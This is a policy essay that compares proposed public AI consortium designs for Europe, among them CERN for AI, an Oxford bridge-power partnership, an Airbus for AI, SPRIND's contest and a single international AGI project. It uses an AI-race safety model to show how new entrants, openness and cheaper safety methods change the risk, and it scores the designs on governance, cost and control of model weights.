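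*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

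A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams and none knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If one team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than losing to an equally careful rival, so it gains about ε × s × e/μ. The lower safety hurts only if the team wins, which happens one time in n, so the cost is ε/n. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

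s = μ ÷ (e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, every team chooses complete safety.

Take μ = 1 and e = 0.5, so that each team values a rival's success half as much as its own. With two teams, s is 1 and there is no risk. With three, s falls to two-thirds, so a third of such races end in disaster. The model gives different results if the teams know more:

| Number of teams | Risk if they know nothing | Risk if each knows its own capability | Risk if all know everyone's |
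|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 63% | 53% |
| 4 | 50% | 68% | 61% |

Knowing more about capabilities makes the race more dangerous because a team that knows it is weak will cut safety to catch up, and a leader will do the same to stay ahead if it sees a rival close behind. With these numbers, the danger is greater when each team knows only its own capability than when it knows every team's, but more enmity between teams can reverse this.

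More teams usually mean more risk. The exception is a race in which each team knows only its own capability, and skill affects who wins much more than cutting corners does. With more teams, the winner is then more likely to be a strong team that doesn't need to take risks.

The percentages are not forecasts, because real companies release one model after another instead of competing in a single race, and a law can set a minimum level of safety for all of them. But the direction of the effect is plausible. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong open-weight model, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI would bring some releases forward.

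### If the new entrant is behind, public or open

If everyone can see how capable the teams are, an entrant that is far behind makes little difference, because the leader's safety depends only on its lead over the second team, divided by e. Suppose the leader's capability is 0.9, the second team's is 0.7, and e is 0.5. The leader chooses a safety of (0.9 − 0.7) ÷ 0.5 = 0.4, so the risk is 60%. Adding a team at 0.3 leaves the risk at 60%, but adding one at 0.8 halves the lead and raises the risk to 80%.

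EUROPA is probably like the team at 0.3, and EFAI would resemble the team at 0.8 only if it nearly caught up. But companies and governments act on what they believe about their rivals. If officials describe a middling model as equal to the best, they could give others a reason to hurry without making the model any more capable.

A public entrant might reduce enmity (e), since companies might mind less about losing to a laboratory that shares its results with everyone. With three teams that know nothing of one another's capabilities, lowering e from one-half to one-third brings the risk from 33% back to zero. But e describes how every team feels about every other, and a friendly European laboratory would give OpenAI and Anthropic no obvious reason to trust each other more. The US and Chinese governments might also see the laboratory as another rival.

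A consortium can also reduce the number of teams. Suppose two companies would otherwise compete with four national projects. With six teams, the formula gives a risk of 67%. If the four projects merge, three teams remain and the risk falls to 33%. Armstrong and colleagues think the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams is to encourage them to merge. This argument applies only if the countries would have built serious competitors on their own, which few of EFAI's founders could afford.

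Openness can increase or reduce the risk, depending on what the entrant publishes. If it publishes better training methods, weaker teams may catch up with the leader. Raising the second team from 0.7 to 0.8 would have the same effect as adding a new competitor at 0.8.

If it publishes cheaper safety methods, everyone has less to gain by skipping them. Armstrong and colleagues do not include this case, but it takes only a small change to their model. Suppose each unit of safety costs a team only k units of speed, so that its score is c − k × s. The formula for teams that know nothing then becomes:

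s = μ ÷ (k × e × n)

With three teams, the risk returns to zero if k is two-thirds. A public developer that reduced the burden of safety by a third for every team would therefore cancel the extra risk from its own entry. Publishing the methods without joining the race would also help.

### Influence from behind the frontier

Organisations that have never trained a frontier model already have a lot of influence over how companies test theirs. In 2024, researchers at Stanford University published Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. The British and American safety institutes used challenges from it to test OpenAI's o1, and Anthropic and xAI have used it too. Britain's AI Security Institute publishes Inspect, a free program for running tests. Apollo Research and METR, which test models for leading companies, have both adopted it.

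Companies adopt such tests because they save work and make results easier to compare. But a test from a developer with weaker models can become too easy. By early 2026, Anthropic's best models solved nearly all of Cybench, so the test could no longer show which was more dangerous. Outsiders need access to the strongest models to write harder tests, and a consortium would have to negotiate that access with its competitors.

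Practices that put companies at a disadvantage have spread much less. Public developers document their training data, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind still publish little about theirs. They have legal and commercial reasons not to, which a public developer's example doesn't remove.

A good example can still help a regulator. If a company claims that nobody can build a useful model while respecting website owners' opt-outs, the AI Office can point to Apertus. The company can reply that Apertus is much weaker than its own models. To answer that objection, a public developer would have to train otherwise identical models with and without the excluded pages and publish the difference. It could do this with modestly sized models, although officials would still have to judge whether the result holds for larger ones.

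Companies might also build on a public model. In *Public AI is the new multilateralism*, Taylor and Tan propose an international laboratory that would train open base models for any company to adapt. They estimate that firms near the frontier, such as Mistral and Cohere, could then spend up to 70% of their pre-training budgets on other work. These firms' models would start without whatever the laboratory had left out of the training data, and such an omission is harder to reverse than a trained refusal. But the firms would switch only if the public model were at least as good as the ones they could train themselves or download from China.

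European consortia have a better chance of influencing private labs through safety tests in smaller languages, because writing these tests requires fluent speakers, not a frontier model. Companies that sell in countries where those languages are spoken also have a commercial reason to run the tests. If a consortium keeps some of the questions private and runs them for companies on request, developers can't train their models on those questions.

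## Which institutional model fits a foundation model consortium

A consortium needs only a few dozen people and a modest budget to write safety tests in Slovenian, but it needs data centres, tight security and an enormous amount of money to compete with OpenAI. Designs for public AI institutions range from a contest among ten small teams to a single international project that would replace the leading companies. Some critics think governments shouldn't build a joint laboratory at all.

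### A CERN for AI

*CERN for AI*, by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, estimated in 2024 that a competitive European laboratory would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over three years. In 2025, Petropoulos and colleagues kept that figure and worked out how to run the laboratory. They expect about €25 billion to go on data centres. At its rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic would spend roughly that much on compute and infrastructure in nine months.

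The laboratory would be a joint undertaking, like EuroHPC. A legal study commissioned for the blueprint compared six existing institutions and preferred this form because it can take money from the EU, member states and companies, and can admit countries outside the EU. It is also fairly quick to set up. EuroHPC started work ten months after the Commission proposed it, whereas a treaty organisation takes years. But EuroHPC adopted restrictive hiring rules and had only 36 staff at the end of 2023. Petropoulos and colleagues want the new laboratory to be free to pay market salaries.

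A board of state representatives would appoint the executive director and approve the largest decisions by a weighted supermajority. Each country's votes would depend partly on how much it paid. The blueprint does not specify the formula. If half the votes were divided equally and half in proportion to funding, a country that paid 40% of the budget in a group of ten would hold 25% of the votes, too few to block a two-thirds majority alone. The Commission might have a seat to break ties.

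The states would have no say in daily work or in which projects get money, because they might favour their own industries. Instead, programme directors would each run a research programme for five to seven years, after a three-month trial in which they defend their plans to outside experts. This copies ARPA, the American defence research agency that funded the early internet.

Two boards of independent experts would oversee the laboratory. The Mission Alignment Board would audit strategic decisions and publish part of its findings. The Scaling and Deployment Board would advise on training larger models and releasing them, help write the safety framework, and check whether staff follow it. Neither could overrule the member states, which would also appoint the boards' first members.

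The laboratory would publish its early models openly. It would license the weights of riskier ones to approved companies, and keep the most dangerous on its own computers, where customers could use them but not copy them. Full members would have votes and access to sensitive work, while partial members would pay less and have less access. A country that shared technology without permission could lose its vote or its membership.

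The most original part of the design is a plan for changing the rules as models improve. The founders would decide in advance which new rules apply once a model crosses a threshold. For example, staff might need security clearance, or a release might need another approval.

### Oxford's partnership of bridge powers

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published its blueprint in November 2025 with 29 authors, including the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. The blueprint is for "bridge powers", countries that have good researchers and some computing power but couldn't keep up with the frontier alone. Suppliers can cut these countries off if they rely on American or Chinese models, but their economies and armies fall behind if they avoid those models.

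The first danger became more concrete in June 2026. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), the American order against Fable 5 required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone until the government lifted the controls.

The blueprint rejects both open-weight models from abroad and national champions as alternatives to a partnership. Open-weight models are good enough for many businesses, but some licences forbid military use, and governments may stop companies from publishing stronger models. National champions duplicate one another's work and tend to stay behind the frontier. A partnership would avoid this duplication by sharing the cost of training.

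The blueprint's cost estimates are probably too low. They start from $480 million for training Grok 4 in 2025 and assume that costs grow 2.4-fold each year, which gives $6.6 billion for a leading training run in 2028. At the 3.5-fold annual growth that Epoch AI reports, the same run would cost about $21 billion.

The blueprint is also optimistic about talent. It counts 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers as having ties to countries other than the United States and China. But this includes researchers who were born elsewhere and now work in California, many of whom may not want to move back.

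The partnership would work from a few central sites, share costs and benefits, develop models responsibly, make decisions quickly, and bet on research that doesn't rely on matching American spending. The blueprint lets the founders set the voting rules and choose whether to license the models, publish them or run them centrally. That may help persuade governments to start negotiating, but it postpones the hardest bargaining.

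### An Airbus for AI

Joshua Tan, Brandon Jackson, Robin Berjon and the economist Diane Coyle proposed an "Airbus for AI" in August 2025. Their brief for Public AI is mainly about products. They argue that research consortia such as OpenEuroLLM are unlikely to affect the market, because twenty partners with separate research agendas have little reason to build a single product that customers want.

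Each country would choose an organisation to take part, such as Mistral in France or the Barcelona Supercomputing Center in Spain. These organisations would form a Public AI Company to train base models and sell access to them under one brand. National companies would adapt the models to local languages and run them in local data centres, much as national airlines fly the same Airbus aircraft.

Public AI wants to start with four laboratories instead of twenty, with no permanent national quotas. A first version would need ten people for three months and about 100,000 GPU-hours of computing, which would cost roughly $150,000. It would use existing open models, so the partners could find out whether anyone wants the product before paying to train their own. If the company failed to grow, it would close under a plan agreed at the start. Few public projects have such a plan, and it would make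 the early spending easier to defend.

The proposal risks repeating a weakness of the original Airbus, whose partners both owned the company and sold parts to it. Mistral would help decide the joint company's strategy while competing with it for customers. A full merger would remove this conflict of interest, but the brief also considers a cooperative or a federation, either of which might leave it in place.

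It also contains little about safety. Its governance passages cover speed, the choice of partners and political interference, but not who could stop a dangerous model.

### SPRIND's competition

Germany's innovation agency has avoided the problem of joint decisions by funding rivals. In July 2026 SPRIND (2026) chose ten teams from Germany, Britain, Switzerland, France and Italy for a €125 million contest. Each gets up to €3 million until February 2027. Up to six then receive €8 million more, and up to three of those receive a final €15.5 million:

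10 × €3 million + 6 × €8 million + 3 × €15.5 million = €124.5 million

To qualify, a team had to promise at least a tenfold improvement in something important, such as energy use or the amount of data needed. Teams therefore could not copy what the leading companies already do. SPRIND takes no shares in the teams and will help the winners try to raise €1 billion each in autumn 2028.

The contest is a cheap way to explore ideas that might make Europe's shortage of computing matter less. Most of the teams will probably fail, but the agency can stop paying them without negotiating with another government. The funding is too small to train a frontier model by current methods. Even if a winner spent its full €26.5 million on computing, leaving nothing for salaries, it could rent only 10 to 20 million GPU-hours at the usual prices, a few times what Apertus needed.

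### A single international project

Other designs aim to end the race between companies rather than join it. MacAskill (2026) sketches one in *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, a note presented as work in progress. It describes a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as people can.

In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, from the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill expects most of the benefit of such a project to come from its monopoly on developing AGI and from making it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. With a monopoly, the project could slow down for safety without a rival overtaking it.

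Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that Intelsat, which Western countries set up in 1964 to run communications satellites, is a better model than CERN or the Manhattan Project because AGI would probably have mainly commercial uses, not scientific or military ones. Members invested in Intelsat and bought its services. The American member started with 61% of the votes, but important decisions also needed the support of other members with at least 12.5% of the votes. Later, each country's votes depended on how much it used the satellites, and the American share fell.

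In the version for AI, a small group of democracies would found the project, and the United States would hold 52% of the votes. The members would share control of the computing power and the model weights and ban anyone else from training frontier models. This is the only design here that directly reduces the number of competitors at the frontier.

Intelsat sold a service from satellites that no customer could copy. A reader commenting on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* doubted that a multilateral project could stop the technology from spreading, and thought this might be reason enough to reject such a project. Strong security would help, but engineers from many countries would still learn how to build the models.

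The monopoly would be even harder to achieve, because American companies would have to give up their most valuable work and China would have to voluntarily stop or fall behind. Intelsat never faced this problem, because almost nobody else could launch communications satellites when it began.

### Is there enough of a plan?

Brundage, who supports a CERN for AI, thinks the biggest obstacle is that nobody has a detailed plan that fits the interests of companies and governments. Without one, people are right to be sceptical of such a large change.

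Brundage's own outline has four steps. Countries and companies would first build chips and data centres that even a powerful state couldn't break into. Next, they would work together on safety and agree on how to proceed. They would then train AI far beyond human ability, and finally share the benefits worldwide. This order makes sense because a thief could otherwise take the most dangerous model before anyone knew how to control it.

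Brundage acknowledges that the project could become a slow bureaucracy. He says its members should avoid voting rules that favour the most timid option, leave companies the work they do better, and decide in advance how to wind the project down. Companies might join because they fear strict regulation or nationalisation, and countries might join to get access to the technology.

Petropoulos and colleagues have since supplied much of the missing detail about boards and legal form, but they haven't shown that governments would pay for a consortium. Companies are also harder to persuade than they were a few years ago, since Anthropic and OpenAI now have tens of billions of dollars in yearly revenue to protect.

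### Would a treaty do more for safety?

Another group of critics thinks a joint laboratory is a distraction. Governments might accept a new laboratory several generations behind the leaders, but it would do little to make the leaders safer. A project that paused the race and merged the companies could make a large difference, but it has almost no political support. These critics think enforceable limits are lacking, not research, so governments should agree on what no developer may do and send inspectors to check. They usually compare this to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites.

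This is a strong argument against building a frontier laboratory for the sake of safety. Armstrong and colleagues' race model shows that a new competitor can add to the pressure to hurry. Limits, by contrast, would apply to the companies that already have the most dangerous models.

It is less convincing as an argument against all joint work. A treaty needs the United States and China to agree, while a few willing countries can start a laboratory next year. Inspectors also need tests that work and people who know how to train a large model, and a public laboratory could provide both. An institution can also come before a treaty, as the IAEA did when it was founded in 1957, eleven years before countries signed the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons.

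MacAskill's single project doesn't avoid the difficulty, because someone would have to enforce its ban on outside training. A country that could negotiate such a ban and inspect for compliance might get much of the safety benefit without a joint laboratory.

### What does the frontier cost?

Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, puts the price of competing at the frontier at about $500 billion over four years:

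| Expense | Estimate |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips, in secure data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Payments to keep voters and host regions on side | $80 billion |
| Pay for about 3,000 staff, including leading researchers | $65 billion |
| Buying parts of existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Using existing supercomputers and renting others at the start | $25 billion |
| Energy and the electricity grid | $13 billion |
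| Foreign AI agents to help write code | $3 billion |

Leicht admits that the figures may be well off but thinks the order of magnitude is right. The estimate for chips and data centres is plausible. They would need 5 to 6 gigawatts, which would cost about $190 billion to $230 billion at typical data centre prices, not including the premium an inexperienced late buyer would pay. The estimate for payments to voters is much more speculative, and governments might make some of those payments anyway.

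The likely founders, the EU, Canada and Australia, would set up something close to a private company, with a separate team of senior officials in each capital to deal with the governments. They would also need American chips, and neither of two proposals for securing them looks safe. Leicht suggests threatening to withhold European chipmaking machines if Washington blocks the sale. Brookings advises against using such suppliers as leverage, because it would invite a confrontation, and wants the partners to stockpile chips and use several suppliers instead.

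Leicht argues against cheaper versions, because a laboratory that stays behind the American leaders isn't worth a large public project. If the United States withholds its best models, a European model that is a year behind won't protect anyone from them. If the United States sells them, Europe can buy the better American model.

The Oxford blueprint disagrees, arguing that a partnership would still bring home researchers, build useful datasets and strengthen local companies even if it never reached the frontier. Temporary losses of access, such as the Fable 5 suspension, also fall between Leicht's two extremes. A hospital that lost its American model for some weeks would benefit from a slightly worse one. Leicht grants that such models are useful where the frontier doesn't matter or the data is too sensitive to share, and supports encouraging them through ordinary economic policy.

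The dilemma is therefore an argument about a project's size. It counts heavily against spending €30 billion on a laboratory whose only purpose is to match the frontier, because the laboratory would probably follow the frontier well but not match it. It doesn't show that EUROPA is a waste of computing time.

Brookings recommends more limited cooperation. Countries would share large training runs, testing and some data, and keep control of applications at home. They would concentrate on AI for industry and infrastructure, where buyers may care more about who controls a system than about its price. Even this would probably cost several hundred billion dollars, far more than existing European funds can supply.

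*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), written by independent experts, concentrates on guaranteed access to foreign models because a successful European project would be very expensive. Access is cheaper but hard to guarantee, since the events of June showed that an American company may be unable to keep a promise its government opposes. A modest public model would at least give the buyer something to fall back on.

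### Scoring the designs

The scores below are judgements about the published designs, and "undecided" means the founders would have to decide. Adding up the scores would be misleading, because a project that publishes harmless models doesn't need to protect its weights.

| Design | Speed of decision | Fair return to members | Control of weights | Independent power to stop | Capability for the money |
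|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN for AI | Fair | Good | Good | Fair | Fair |
| Oxford partnership | Undecided | Fair | Undecided | Undecided | Fair |
| Airbus for AI | Good | Fair | Poor | Poor | Good |
| SPRIND's competition | Good | Poor | Poor | Poor | Fair |
| Single international project | Fair | Fair | Good | Fair | Good |

The models differ in how quickly they can make decisions. SPRIND's teams can each change course in an afternoon, and the Airbus design would be nearly as quick if the partners really merged. CERN for AI lets its director manage daily work independently, but large training runs and releases would need the states' approval. In a single project, a country with 52% of the votes could make decisions quickly once the project existed, but negotiating the treaty might take years. The Oxford blueprint calls for quick decisions but doesn't explain how the members would reach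 them.

**Fair return to members.** CERN for AI does best because it can spread its open research programmes across many countries and keep only the sensitive work in one place. That satisfies some of the demand for industrial return without dividing up the model. In the Airbus design, every country would get its own version of the model, but only a few would do the interesting work at first. The Oxford partnership promises licences in proportion to contributions but leaves the terms for later. A single project would pay its shareholders, though one country would control it. SPRIND is a poor example for other governments of how to share costs, since Germany pays for everything though only three of the ten teams are German.

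**Control of weights.** CERN for AI and the single project both plan for strong security and restrict who may hold a dangerous model. The single project would lose more from a leak, because its monopoly depends on nobody else having the technology. The Airbus design gives every national company its own copy to alter and run, so the model would be only as secure as the least careful company keeps it. SPRIND's ten companies would presumably each decide how to protect their own weights. Control in the Oxford partnership could be tight or loose, depending on whether the founders publish, license or keep their models.

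**Independent power to stop.** No design gives an outside body a veto like the French nuclear regulator's over ITER. CERN for AI comes closest. Its experts don't answer to the director and can publish some of their criticism, but the states that want the model make the final decision. In the single project, a partner that held part of the key could refuse to unlock the weights. That would be a real check on the United States, though the partner would also be an investor in the project. SPRIND's jury can end a team's funding, but it bases that decision on progress. The Airbus design doesn't name anyone who could stop the work. The Oxford partnership commits its members to responsible development but doesn't specify how they should achieve it.

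A single project would get a lot of capability for its money if the leading companies joined, because it would start with the best models and wouldn't have to pay for the same experiments several times. The Airbus design is also good value, because it begins with free models and spends more only if customers appear. CERN for AI would buy a lot of computing, but not enough to match companies that spend as much in a year as its entire budget. The Oxford partnership would save money by sharing training, but could lose some of those savings by spreading the work over several sites. SPRIND's contest is cheap and might find something remarkable, but it is more likely to produce several good start-ups.

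### How the purpose changes the answer

For open multilingual models, the best choice is a small version of the Airbus design, with a grant consortium around it. One centre would train the model, and partners in each country would collect texts and test the results. The main purpose is to serve languages that companies neglect, so each country's fair return would be a model that tests well in its own language. Security and an outside veto matter less while stronger models are already free to download. The partners would still need someone to run basic safety tests and delay the release if the model fails them.

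A consortium for safety research has less need for its own frontier model. It needs researchers, access to other developers' models, and enough independence to publish unfavorable findings. It could carry out Brundage's first two steps, on security and safety, and decide on the third later. It could distribute part of its budget through a contest like SPRIND's, because nobody knows which safety methods will work on stronger models and small teams can try several at once. The rest could fund a secure central laboratory where outside researchers study models that companies won't let them copy. The laboratory could also train inspectors if governments ever agree on a treaty. It should not sell models, so that companies have less reason to treat it as a rival.

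A public frontier laboratory needs the structure of a company, because a council of states can't manage research that changes every few weeks. The best starting point among the published designs is CERN for AI's security and release policy, combined with Leicht's separation of managers from governments. The founders would have to add an outside regulator with the conditions that made the French veto work, including its own experts and computing time. They would also need a budget closer to Leicht's than to any a government has offered. If they can't raise it, they should choose one of the other two purposes, since a weaker laboratory could add to the race without giving its members much protection.

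Merging the leading companies into one international project could do more to reduce the AI race than creating a separate public laboratory. A merger would make sense if governments came to see the race itself as the main danger, and if the United States and China both accepted limits. Until then, the proposal is more useful as a draft treaty to keep ready than as a plan for a consortium.

### Where OpenEuroLLM, EUROPA and EFAI fit

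OpenEuroLLM is the kind of consortium that Public AI criticises, with twenty partners and no product to sell. The criticism is fair about speed and market prospects. But a language that few people speak may never support a product, and universities are good at collecting texts and judging translations. OpenEuroLLM would fit its purpose better if one partner had clear authority over the final training run and release, while the others kept the work they already do well. Public AI still suggests it as a possible partner for launching the new company.

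EUROPA is closest to SPRIND's contest, except that the public picked one winner at the start and gets open weights in return. Domyn can decide quickly, and every country gets the model regardless of how much it paid. The arrangement is good value if Domyn delivers, but the public has less protection if it doesn't, because there is no second team to take over. Public AI also warns that foreign buyers can acquire companies that the public helped build, as AMD did with Silo AI. Domyn's future models could also come under foreign ownership, although the published weights would remain available.

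On paper, EFAI looks most like CERN for AI. It has several founding states, private money, a non-profit mission and a legal form that keeps governments in the majority. But CERN for AI would spend about 30 times as much a year, even counting the value of EFAI's promised GPU-hours. Leicht complains that EU institutions turn lofty ambitions into "massively underfunded subsidies for blue-skies research". That criticism is too harsh if research is the goal. SPRIND is making similar bets with much less money, and EFAI could give the most promising ones far more computing power.

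EFAI's founders have not clearly chosen between these roles. The Élysée promises breakthroughs through open science and a new generation of start-ups, which suits a research laboratory. CFG wants it to avoid making decisions by consensus and to take on security-sensitive work, which would require some secrecy. EFAI could do both open and security-sensitive work if it separated them from the beginning, but that would mean paying for secure computers and vetting staff before it had anything dangerous to protect.

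With its present budget, EFAI makes most sense as an open research laboratory with a strong safety group. Its statutes could still include the rule changes that Petropoulos and colleagues propose agreeing in advance, in case one of its methods works unusually well. For example, the statutes could require an outside body's consent before EFAI releases any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. EFAI might reach that level with its first large model if it used most of a year's compute for final training runs on that model.
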